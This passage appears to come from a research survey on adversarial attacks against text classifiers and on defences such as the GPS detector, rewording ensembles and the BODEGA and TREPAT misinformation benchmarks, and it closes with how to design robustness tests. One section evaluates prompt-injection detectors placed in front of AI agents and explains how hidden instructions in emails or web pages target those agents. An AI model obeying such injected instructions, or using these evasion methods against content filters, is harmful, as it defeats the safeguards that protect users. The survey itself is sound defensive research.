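The larger search allowed far more editing than an attack on a classifier normally would. In one example, an irrelevant passage about trees needed 407 simple edits to rank first for a query about caffeine, and by then its second half was gibberish. The attacker had no meaning to preserve in that passage, but someone disguising an abusive comment would have to make far fewer edits to keep its meaning intact.

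### Detecting attacked texts by masking words

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector for attacked texts. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) describes a three-step detector based on the idea that attacked texts lie close to the boundary between classes, where small changes have large effects.

1. Rank the words by the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each word's embedding, and keep the top 20.
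2. Mask these words one at a time. If $e$ is the vector for the whole text and $\tilde{e}_k$ the vector with word $k$ masked, the word's sensitivity is $s_k = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde{e}_k)$.
3. Feed the importance and sensitivity scores, in the order of the words in the text, to a small neural network that labels the text as attacked or ordinary.

The detector needs access to the classifier's gradients, which an operator normally has. The operator doesn't need to identify which attack produced a new text, but the detector's network must be trained on labelled examples of attacks.

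Masking a word moved the vector about twice as far in attacked texts as in ordinary ones, 0.028 compared with 0.014 on average. The ratio was nearly the same when Tuck and Verma masked random words, so the instability isn't limited to the words the attacker changed.

The detector was tested on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the classifiers under attack. Each combination of dataset, classifier and attack had 5,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. Attacked texts were included only if they had fooled the classifier. When training and test texts came from the same attack, the detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% and averaged 88.5%. Five of the six results for BERT-Attack were below 85%, while all the results for TextFooler and DeepWordBug were above 85%.

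The transfer tests report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged texts that really were attacked) and recall $R$ (the share of attacked texts that the detector flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Tuck and Verma trained the detectors on one attack at a time, using IMDB and Yelp reviews. They included two competing detectors, TextShield and the sharpness detector. TextShield feeds four measures of word importance to small neural networks. The sharpness detector flags a text if small shifts in its embeddings can raise the classifier's loss by more than a fixed threshold.

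| Tested on | Trained on | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.829 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.829 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack | 0.844 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
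| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.839 | 0.794 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.839 |

GPS was worse at detecting an attack when it had been trained on a different one. Trained on DeepWordBug, it scored 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. A detector that flagged every text would score 0.667 if half of the test texts were attacked, as in training. Trained on BERT-Attack, GPS scored 0.844 on that attack and 0.862 on DeepWordBug, which is easier to detect. Training on the other attack therefore lowered its score by almost 20 points on BERT-Attack and about 8 on DeepWordBug.

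The sharpness detector's score hardly depended on the training attack, presumably because the detector learns little more than a threshold. That threshold worked much less well on new data. The detector's score fell from 0.913 to 0.755 when it was trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, and from 0.886 to 0.765 in the reverse direction.

GPS transferred better between these datasets. It scored 0.878 on IMDB when trained on Yelp, compared with 0.902 when trained on IMDB. On Yelp, it scored 0.855 when trained on IMDB, compared with 0.883 when trained on Yelp. Both datasets consist of reviews labelled by sentiment, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPS would handle larger shifts of topic and genre.

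When Tuck and Verma changed the classifier under attack, GPS trained on texts that fooled RoBERTa scored 0.827 on texts that fooled DeBERTa. When they swapped the training and test sets, it scored 0.880. They attribute the difference to DeBERTa's larger size and different design. A simpler reason is that texts that fooled RoBERTa are easier to detect. GPS scored 0.886 when trained and tested on RoBERTa texts, compared with 0.852 when trained and tested on DeBERTa texts. Training on the other classifier's texts therefore lowered the score by 0.025 on DeBERTa texts and 0.006 on RoBERTa texts.

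### How the number of altered words matters

In an extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma (2025) grouped attacked texts by the number of altered words and measured what share of those words ranked in the top 20. For Yelp reviews that fooled RoBERTa, the gradient ranking placed more than 80% of the altered words in the top 20 when the attack had changed one to six words, but the share fell as the number of changes rose. A ranking based on attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on the others, placed less than 40% in the top 20 for the most heavily edited reviews.

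Part of this fall is unavoidable, since a list of 20 words can't contain more than half of 40 altered ones. The results also measure how well the rankings find altered words, and better rankings don't always mean better detection of attacked texts. Across the datasets, classifiers and ranking methods, the two were correlated for BERT-Attack (a rank correlation of 0.66) and TextFooler (0.52), but not for DeepWordBug (−0.10). GPS also kept over 98% of its performance when it masked five words instead of 50. A heavily edited text may therefore be easy to detect even if the detector misses most of the changes, but Tuck and Verma don't report detection rates by number of altered words.

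### Does protection pass only from strong attacks to weak ones?

Tuck and Verma think training on DeepWordBug transfers poorly to BERT-Attack because DeepWordBug is the weakest of their three attacks. In their view, training on a weaker attack can't fully prepare a detector for a stronger one, while the reverse works. This fits what Howe and colleagues found when they trained on random tokens and tested with GCG.

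But Tuck and Verma judge DeepWordBug's strength by how easily detectors catch it, not by how well it fools a classifier. In the tests by Raina and colleagues, DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of ordinary DeBERTa to 20.1%, compared with 17.8% for TextFooler and 31.4% for BAE, the weakest of the four attacks. Training on DeepWordBug texts helped least against BAE. These results give no sign that protection passes more easily to weaker attacks, though the gains against the three unseen attacks differ by only about two points, which is too little to show that it passes more easily to stronger ones.

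The ranking models don't support the rule either. Gradient-guided swaps were clearly stronger than simple edits against untrained retrievers and rerankers. Yet training rerankers on simple edits raised the number of gradient-guided swaps needed from 62 to 168, close to the 188 achieved by training on the swaps themselves. Training on swaps raised the number of simple edits needed from 122 to 204, far below the 450 achieved by training on simple edits. Reward models seem to fit the rule better, because training on swaps protected them from simple edits as well as training on simple edits did. But the two attacks were about equally strong against untrained reward models, so strength can't explain the difference. The researchers also set the weight $w$ separately for each kind of training, so these comparisons don't control for the amount of training.

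The kind of edit explains more of the results. Training on misspellings did little to protect Raina and colleagues' classifier when an attacker replaced whole words. The contrast was sharper for rerankers. After strong training on simple edits, inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised its score slightly more often, with the success rate increasing from 21.1% to 23.4%. Training on inserted text cut this rate to below 0.5%, but gradient-guided swaps then succeeded always or almost always.

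A detector may also fail on a new attack because it learned to rely on an easy clue in its training texts. Tuck and Verma tested a version of GPS that masks random words. On IMDB, it identified DeepWordBug texts with 93% to 94% accuracy, TextFooler texts with 73% to 85%, and BERT-Attack texts with 61% to 74%. A network trained only on DeepWordBug's misspelled reviews could do well by relying on general instability, which is a weaker clue in BERT-Attack texts. This would fit the fairly good transfer from DeepWordBug to TextFooler and the poor transfer to BERT-Attack. On Yelp, however, accuracy varied less across the three attacks, so the explanation is incomplete.

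### Defences built for many attacks at once

Defenders who can't predict the attack can prepare for several kinds. The study of ranking models combined simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted text and PGD in training, all at moderate strength. The table shows attack success before and after this training, which did not include swaps suggested by a language model.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
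|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |

Combined training covered a wider range of attacks than any single method, and changed the models' quality on ordinary texts by less than one point. It was not always the best defence against a particular attack. For example, training rerankers only on gradient-guided swaps, also at moderate strength, cut the success rate of those swaps to 88.3%.

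The attack left out of training remained almost as successful as before, but the average number of edits it needed rose from 34 to 44 for retrievers, from 88 to 116 for rerankers and from 49 to 83 for reward models. Some of its successes may not be real errors. In the example with the passage about trees, the swaps introduced coffee cravings, which brought the text closer to the query about caffeine.

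A leave-one-out test is harder when the attack left out differs more from those in training. In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained their detector on several attacks in equal shares, excluding the one they were testing. To test a genetic attack, for instance, they trained on PWWS, TextFooler and an improved version of the genetic attack. All four replace words, so this test doesn't show how the detector would handle misspellings.

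Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tried to build a defence that doesn't depend on the kind of edit an attacker makes. They use LLaMA, an open language model, to reword each text several times without changing its meaning. The classifier scores the original and all the rewordings, and the system averages the probabilities. Rewording should remove the attacker's edits, whether they changed letters, words or whole phrases.

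They support this with a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision. If the classifier's probability for a text of this meaning has mean $\mu$ on the correct side of the decision threshold $\varepsilon$, and variance $\sigma^2$, then with $N$ rewordings

$$P(\text{correct}) \geq 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}, \qquad \delta = |\mu - \varepsilon|$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.2$ and nine rewordings, the bound is 77.5%. But this calculation treats the errors on different rewordings as uncorrelated, and rewordings of the same message are likely to share some errors. If the correlation were 0.5, the variance of the average would be at least half of $\sigma^2$, and in this example no number of rewordings would give a useful guarantee.

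Chai and colleagues tested the idea on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The table shows attack success on the rumour dataset, which contains 6,425 tweets. TFAdjusted is a variant of TextFooler, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, and ExplainDrive finds the most influential words and edits them in several ways.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
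|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Training on attacked texts | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Language model cleans the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Rewordings, one classifier | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five classifiers, most certain prediction | 17.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| Rewordings, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

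SAFER's random synonyms gave no protection against the rephrasing attack. Rewording with a single classifier cut the success of all four attacks, but so did a rival method that Chai and colleagues included, an ensemble that picks the most certain of five predictions. The full combination was best in every column. It also takes a lot of computation, because a language model must reword every incoming text several times and five classifiers must then process each version.

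The final system adds adversarial training and a small network that weights each prediction. Chai and colleagues trained it on DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT, but not ExplainDrive. Attack success was 10.6% for the three known attacks and 13.2% for ExplainDrive. ExplainDrive was also the most successful attack on undefended BERT, so its higher rate here may not be due to its absence from training.

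The gain from adversarial training is a better measure of transfer. The training raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.6% under the three attacks it included, and from 79.3% to 82.9% under ExplainDrive, which it did not include. The gain was therefore almost as large against the new attack (3.6 points) as against the known ones (3.9 points). That is much better transfer than Raina and colleagues found with DeepWordBug alone, but ExplainDrive makes some of the same kinds of edit as the attacks in training.

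Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector. But in this last experiment, they apparently tested every defence on the same set of attacked texts. An attacker who knew about the rewording step could search for edits that still mislead the classifiers after a language model has rewritten the text.

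## How much do the task, the length of the text and the source of the data matter?

Researchers use the word "generalisation" for three different changes. In the first, a developer uses the same defence to train a new classifier for another task, such as classifying film reviews instead of news topics. In the second, the classifier stays the same but the texts come from a new source, as when a detector trained on scientific abstracts is used on forum posts. This is a distribution shift, and it causes errors even without an attacker. In the third, the texts come from a new source and someone also edits them to fool the detector. A detector may handle unfamiliar text and attacks separately but still fail when they occur together.

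A defence that helps on one task can make a classifier more vulnerable on another. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, TA-VAT, which shifts embeddings during training, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 12 points on news articles (AG News) and 18 on film reviews (IMDB). When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a detector of machine-written text in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, TextFooler's success rate rose from 72.3% to 94.0%. They used another model from the BERT family, not BERT itself, so the task may not be the only cause.

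### Are longer texts harder to defend?

In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of AG News items and about 89% of IMDB reviews, which are almost five times as long. The gap was wider with BERT-Attack, which succeeded on about 71% of AG News items and 94% of IMDB reviews. Under TextFooler, all of the eleven defences except PGD and SAFER were also less accurate on IMDB than on AG News.

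A longer text gives the attacker more places to edit. Under the benchmark's limits, an average review has about $3.5 \times 10^{61}$ possible edited versions, compared with $6 \times 10^{32}$ for a news item. The attacker could also make more queries when attacking a review.

Suppose each word has a 1% chance of being a weak point, where a single replacement changes the label. The chance that a text of $L$ words has at least one weak point is

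$$1 - 0.99^{L}$$

which is 36% for 44 words and 88% for 208. But a long text also repeats its message, so each word usually matters less. If the chance per word fell in proportion to length, to 0.21% for the review, the result would be 36% again. Extra length helps the attacker only if the number of places to edit grows faster than the influence of each word shrinks.

The comparison between AG News and IMDB can't show which effect is larger, because the two experiments differ in much more than text length. The tasks are different, and a few words often decide the sentiment of a review. The attacker could also change more words in a review than in a news item, and Li and colleagues gave some defences different settings on the two datasets.

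Film reviews give a better comparison of short and long texts, because the task stays the same. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the long reviews were slightly harder to attack. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the long reviews in IMDB, compared with 91.1% of the short ones in MR. Much of the gap between AG News and IMDB may therefore come from the task.

### Four misinformation tasks

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark that covers a wider range of text lengths and tasks. It simulates attacks on content filters like those a social network might use. Its four tasks are to recognise news articles from hyperpartisan outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that spread rumours. Each task has about 400 texts to attack.

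The attacker knows the classifier's general design, has its training data, sees its score and can query it any number of times. The four classifiers are a small recurrent network with a million parameters, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model.

Przybyła and colleagues didn't want to set a minimum similarity, because nobody knows how many words of a news story can change before its credibility does. They let the attacker make any change and lower the score for large ones:

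$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{label change} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

The first factor is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model trained to assess whether two sentences mean the same thing. The benchmark runs it on each pair of matching sentences and averages the results. The third is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The final score is the average over all the texts, so a high score means a successful attack and a weak classifier.

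One propaganda sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left". BERT-Attack tried 26 versions and succeeded when it replaced "Despite" with "Given". This takes six character edits in a sentence of 131 characters, so the character similarity is $1 - 6/131$, or 0.95. With a semantic similarity of 0.80, the BODEGA score would be 0.76. The edit changes the sentence's logic but keeps the loaded phrase about hysteria, so the correct label is still propaganda.

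The table shows the results for BERT-Attack, averaged over the four classifiers. The average lengths come from a follow-up paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

| Task | Average words | Labels changed | Queries per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% | 76 | 0.46 |
| Fact checking | 41 | 83% | 153 | 0.57 |
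| Rumours | 320 | 62% | 860 | 0.25 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% | 910 | 0.56 |

The longest texts, news articles, were the easiest to attack, and the second longest, rumour threads, were the hardest. Length alone predicts the number of queries much better than it predicts how easy a text is to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a rumour thread gives some sign of the thread's credibility, so the attacker has to change many posts. A news article is easier to attack because changing one sentence leaves its overall message intact.

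BERT-Attack had the highest score of the eight attacks on every task except propaganda. A genetic attack scored highest on propaganda, at 0.49, but it used 887 queries per sentence, while no other attack used more than about 130. DeepWordBug's misspellings kept the texts closest to the originals but changed only 19% to 33% of the labels.

The attacker's goal also changed the results. When any change of label counted, the best attack on the BERT rumour classifier scored 0.20. When the attacker only had to make correctly identified rumours pass as reliable, the best attack scored 0.39 and used 174 queries instead of 4,425. Two-thirds of the threads are not rumours, so the classifier may be biased towards that label. The rumour task also has a distribution shift, because the test threads all concern the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while the training threads concern five other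 events. BODEGA has no test on threads from the training events, so it can't show how much this shift affects the results.

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring edits for each task, all made by BERT-Attack against the recurrent network, and judged that 82.5% kept enough of the original meaning. Of the 14 that failed, eight were for rumours, five for fact checking, one for hyperpartisan news and none for propaganda. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed "American 1986 film" to "American 1987 film", which made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer. The share of invalid edits is probably higher among those with lower scores.

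Whether the larger Gemma is more robust than BERT depends on the task, as in other comparisons of model size. The paper's abstract reports that attacks on Gemma are up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This is the relative difference in BODEGA score for fact checking, where the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. Gemma was also less robust on propaganda and rumours, by 0.03 and 0.05, but it was much more robust on hyperpartisan news, with a score of 0.31 compared with 0.57 for BERT.

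### What changes when the attacker has only 50 queries

In 2024 CheckThat!, a series of competitions on detecting misinformation, included a robustness task based on BODEGA. The teams built attacks to fool classifiers, so the task did not compare defences. Some teams altered characters, some replaced words with a language model's suggestions, and some did both. According to Przybyła and colleagues, the best attacks replaced words one after another and sometimes needed several thousand queries per text. Human judges found that the replacements often changed the meaning of a whole phrase, and the automatic similarity scores agreed poorly with their judgement.

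The follow-up study therefore limited the attacker to 50 queries per text, after estimating that social networks allow users 10 to 100 posts a day. It introduced TREPAT, the rephrasing attack that Chai and colleagues later used to test their defence. A simple version of TREPAT submits a language model's rewordings whole, while the full version splits them into small changes and searches for a combination that changes the classifier's label. The table shows the share of BERT's labels that each attack changed.

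| Task | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Fact checking | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

Without a query limit, BERT-Attack changed 90% of the labels on hyperpartisan news. With a limit of 50 queries it changed none, because ranking the words of a 709-word article takes far more queries than that. Under a fixed limit, longer texts are therefore better protected against attacks that test every word first, but length helps much less against TREPAT, which doesn't have to do this.

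TREPAT's lead depends on the query limit. Przybyła and colleagues also tried limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries, and at 250 an attack from the CheckThat! competition, designed for unlimited queries, did better. The simple version of TREPAT had a high success rate on propaganda, but its average semantic similarity was only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full version.

Two linguists compared edits by TREPAT with edits by the strongest rival attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they said TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Its language was less natural than the rival's on fact checking and slightly more natural on the other tasks. All these attacks used the classifier's numerical score, which real platforms seldom reveal.

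### Machine-written text from new subjects and new models

Detectors of machine-written text allow a clearer test of distribution shift because researchers can vary the subject, the model that wrote the text and the attack separately. For *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) collected human-written scientific abstracts, news, stories and business reviews, and had four language models write texts of the same kinds. They then altered the machine-written texts by asking for a more human style, paraphrasing, making small edits to letters, words or sentences, or mixing in sentences from elsewhere.

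They trained RoBERTa on one subject at a time and tested it on all four. The table shows the F1 score, in per cent.

| Trained on | Abstracts | News | Stories | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 100.0 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| News | 68.4 | 99.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| Stories | 78.6 | 72.7 | 99.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | 82.6 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 99.5 |

The detectors average 99.8% on the subject they were trained on and 77.4% on the other three. The detector trained on news was nearly useless on reviews, where it scored barely above the 66.7% that flagging every text would give on a balanced test. Wu and colleagues report an average of 83.0% for transfer between subjects, but that figure includes each detector's result on its own training subject.

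RoBERTa did better on text from unfamiliar models, averaging 89.2%, and on unfamiliar attacks, averaging about 90%. But it scored only 62.9% on text from Claude after training on text from GPT-3.5, and 64.3% on texts with small edits when its training data included no attacked text. After training on small edits, it scored 87% to 91% on the other three attacks.

*DetectRL* doesn't show how well RoBERTa works when both the subject and the attack are new. The tests on new subjects used attacks that were also in RoBERTa's training data, and the tests on new attacks used familiar subjects.

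Wu and colleagues also tested "zero-shot" detectors, which need no training on labelled examples. Most of them measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The paper reports their AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. The average fell from 77.7% on unaltered text to 39.2% after small edits to the machine-written text. Guessing would give 50%, so the detectors tended to rate the edited text as more human than human writing. Typos and odd words make a text less predictable, and these detectors score less predictable text as more human. The same edits to the human texts raised the average to 87.9%.

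The AUROC of these detectors rose steadily with the length of the test text, presumably because more words give more evidence. The trained detectors improved until the test texts reached the length of their training texts, 160 to 180 words, and then got slightly worse. Longer texts can therefore help a detector even though they give an attacker more places to edit.

### New subjects and attacks together

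Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing new sources and attacks together in *Kill two birds with one stone*. They introduce DP-Net, which adds random noise to the embeddings during training. A second program, trained by trial and error, keeps adjusting the average and spread of the noise. They reason that new sources and attacks both move texts away from the training data, so training with suitable noise should help with both.

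Every detector was trained on scientific abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. An ordinary RoBERTa then got 98.0% and 99.8% right on abstracts that involved two other models. On text from Wikipedia, Reddit, a how-to site and peer reviews, it got only 47% to 55% right, even though ChatGPT had written much of the machine text. Its F1 scores on most of these sources were close to 68%, so it was flagging nearly everything as machine-written, including almost all the human text. The change of subject caused this without any attacker.

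DP-Net averaged 86.1% over the seven new sources. Zhou and colleagues then attacked it on three of them. The table shows DP-Net's results in per cent.

| Source and writing model | Unaltered | Synonyms | Paraphrase by Flan-T5 | Paraphrase by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, ChatGPT | 96.0 | 94.6 | 76.5 | 96.4 |
| Reddit, ChatGPT | 89.6 | 90.3 | 67.9 | 91.9 |
| Reddit, Davinci | 87.7 | 88.8 | 61.8 | 91.8 |
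| Average | 91.13 | 91.25 | 68.73 | 93.37 |

The paper calls the 91.25% and 68.73% accuracy in its text but AUROC in its table. The figures for unaltered text appear under both names, so small differences between the columns mean little.

Replacing a fixed 20% of the words with synonyms did no measurable harm, but Zhou and colleagues describe no search for the words that matter most to the detector, so TextFooler would be a harder test. The result of a paraphrase attack depends on which model does the paraphrasing. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, cut the average by 22 points, while ChatGPT raised it slightly. DP-Net had been trained on ChatGPT's writing, so a ChatGPT paraphrase probably made the texts more like its training data.

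*WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows a trade-off between detecting attacked texts and detecting text from newer language models. The researchers use a small language model to estimate how probable each word fragment is. They treat the sequence of probabilities as a signal, split it into fast and slow fluctuations, and train a network to recognise the patterns of machine writing. They trained one version with attacked texts and one without. The table shows AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1.

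| Test texts | Trained without attacked texts | Trained with attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and models, including 11 attacks | 0.836 | 0.979 |
| Medical and legal texts | 0.826 | 0.956 |
| Versions of GPT-4o | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Versions of Claude Sonnet | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.784 | 0.739 |

Training on attacked texts improved results on attacks and unfamiliar subjects, but lowered them on text from newer models by 4 to 6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training blurs the line between human and machine writing. The larger training set also included texts generated with more varied settings, which may have contributed to the drop. The study tested each kind of change separately, so it did not cover attacked medical texts, for example.

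A detector with an AUROC of 0.979 can still make many errors. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that their detector wrongly flagged only one human-written text in a thousand, it caught 54.7% of the machine-written texts, while the version trained without attacked texts caught 7.8%.

A change of source seems to hurt defenders more than attackers. Li and colleagues, who tested TA-VAT on such a detector, also built an attack that uses a substitute model to choose which words to change. It succeeded on 96.6% of texts when the substitute was trained on the same dataset as the detector, and on 95.7% when it was trained on a different one. The attacker could still query the real detector, and these queries probably made up for most of the mismatch.

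### Prompt-injection detectors and false alarms

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in an email, web page or other text in the hope that an AI agent will obey it. Many developers place a small classifier between the agent and the text it reads. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined whether published scores predict how well fifteen of these detectors work inside an agent.

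Liu used two benchmarks that simulate an agent's work, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran each task's correct sequence of actions without a language model. The tools' replies contained no attack, so any alarm was false. Liu then inserted known attacks, ran the same actions again and labelled every reply that had changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming questions. The table shows five of the detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's normal threshold, but for the detection columns Liu adjusted the threshold to allow 1% false alarms.

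| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

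PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and almost useless on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of detectors and 0 if they agree on only half. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false-alarm rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails.

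A task can involve several replies, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless replies in AgentDojo, including the message "Password updated", and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high. If one reply in a thousand is malicious, a detector with that false-alarm rate that catches 82% of attacks raises about twelve false alarms for every attack it catches.

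The training data explains part of the pattern. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. When the instructions appeared inside the agent's data, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs was trained on text in the form an agent receives, and it led both agent benchmarks although Liu found no overlap between its training data and their attacks. Training on the form of the input evidently mattered more than training on the attack. The detection rates are probably optimistic, because Liu used only fixed attacks and chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used for testing.

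*WAInjectBench* (2025), which covers agents that browse the web, also found that detection performance varied widely between sources of malicious text, and that two of its detectors generalised poorly. On some emails, messages and pop-ups, a combination of detectors did much better than the best single one.

When the data changes, harmless text can be harder to classify than attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data flagged about a third of the harmless prompts they took from public collections. They deliberately chose prompts related to security, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms. For the three kinds of detector they trained themselves, no threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on these prompts. The lowest average false-alarm rates they could reach were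 between 23% and 28%.

Shire and Kim also tried the usual remedy of expanding the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This removed nearly all the false alarms on test prompts built in a similar way, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Adding more examples of the same kind did not close the gap. Shire and Kim did not try examples matched to the public collections.

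The type of error also varied with the subject. On text about programming code, one detector caught only 43.5% of attacks, although it caught nearly all of them elsewhere. On legal text, a simpler detector based on word frequencies caught as many attacks as before but flagged 25.2% of harmless prompts. A single accuracy figure for "new data" would not show whether a detector had missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts.

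The choice of harmless texts affects a detector's test results as much as the choice of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three unseen test sets for this reason. The first pairs harmful requests with everyday instructions, the second pairs injections with harmless prompts designed to look like them, and the third, which is larger, contains injections and harmless prompts that were not designed to look alike. A detector that reacts mainly to suspicious words could do well on the first set and still flag many of the harmless prompts in the second.

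## How should a thorough test of a defence be designed?

A good test varies the strength of the attack, the kind of edit, the data and the classifier, because each can change how well a defence works. Nobody can test every combination, so the tester has to pick the ones most likely to expose a weakness and measure each precisely enough to tell a real gain from chance.

### Decisions to make before the first attack

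1. State the threat model. Write down whether the attacker sees class probabilities or only labels, which edits are allowed, and how many words and queries the attacker may use. Include at least one attacker who knows how the defence works, because fixed attacks alone can't rule out false robustness.
2. Choose attacks that edit text in different ways, and keep some out of development. Gupta and colleagues trained their rewriting model only on TextFooler's edits and then tested it against four other attacks too. PWWS and BAE replace words, as TextFooler does, so DeepWordBug's misspellings were the better test of transfer. A held-out attack stops being held out once a developer uses it to tune a setting.
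3. Vary the strength over a range. The curves of two defences can cross, and a single budget shows only one side of the crossing.
4. Vary the dataset and the classifier. When Gupta and colleagues moved a rewriter trained on SST-2 film reviews to AG News, it still improved robustness by more than 10%.
5. Attack the undefended classifier in every combination, with the same software, settings and texts. A figure from an earlier paper is no substitute, since results for undefended BERT already differ between studies.
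6. Report clean accuracy and cost alongside robustness.

Gupta and colleagues show why clean accuracy matters. On MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, Sample Shielding scored best under attack of all the defences they compared, but its clean accuracy was close to guessing. The score they used was 100% minus the attack success rate, which ignores every text the classifier got wrong before the attack.

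A thorough test should measure how much time a defence adds to both training and use. Wang and Lin found that training with PGD took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training on the sentence pairs of MRPC, but 4.1 times as long on the SIQA questions, so training time should be measured on more than one dataset. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, timed several detectors on 1,500 SST-2 reviews. Classifying the reviews took 3.4 seconds without a detector, 3.6 seconds with their own detector and 76.8 seconds with a rival, RDE.

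### A small grid and its size

Even a modest plan needs many runs.

| What varies | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | AG News, IMDB | 2 |
| Classifier | BERT, DeBERTa | 2 |
| Defence | None, the new defence | 2 |
| Training run | Three random seeds | 3 |
| Attack | TextFooler, DeepWordBug, a hard-label attack, an adaptive attack | 4 |
| Words the attacker may change | 5%, 15%, 30% | 3 |

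The first four rows give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 classifiers to train. Each faces 4 × 3 = 12 attacks, which makes 288 attack runs, or 288,000 attacked texts at 1,000 per run. Each additional defence adds 144 runs.

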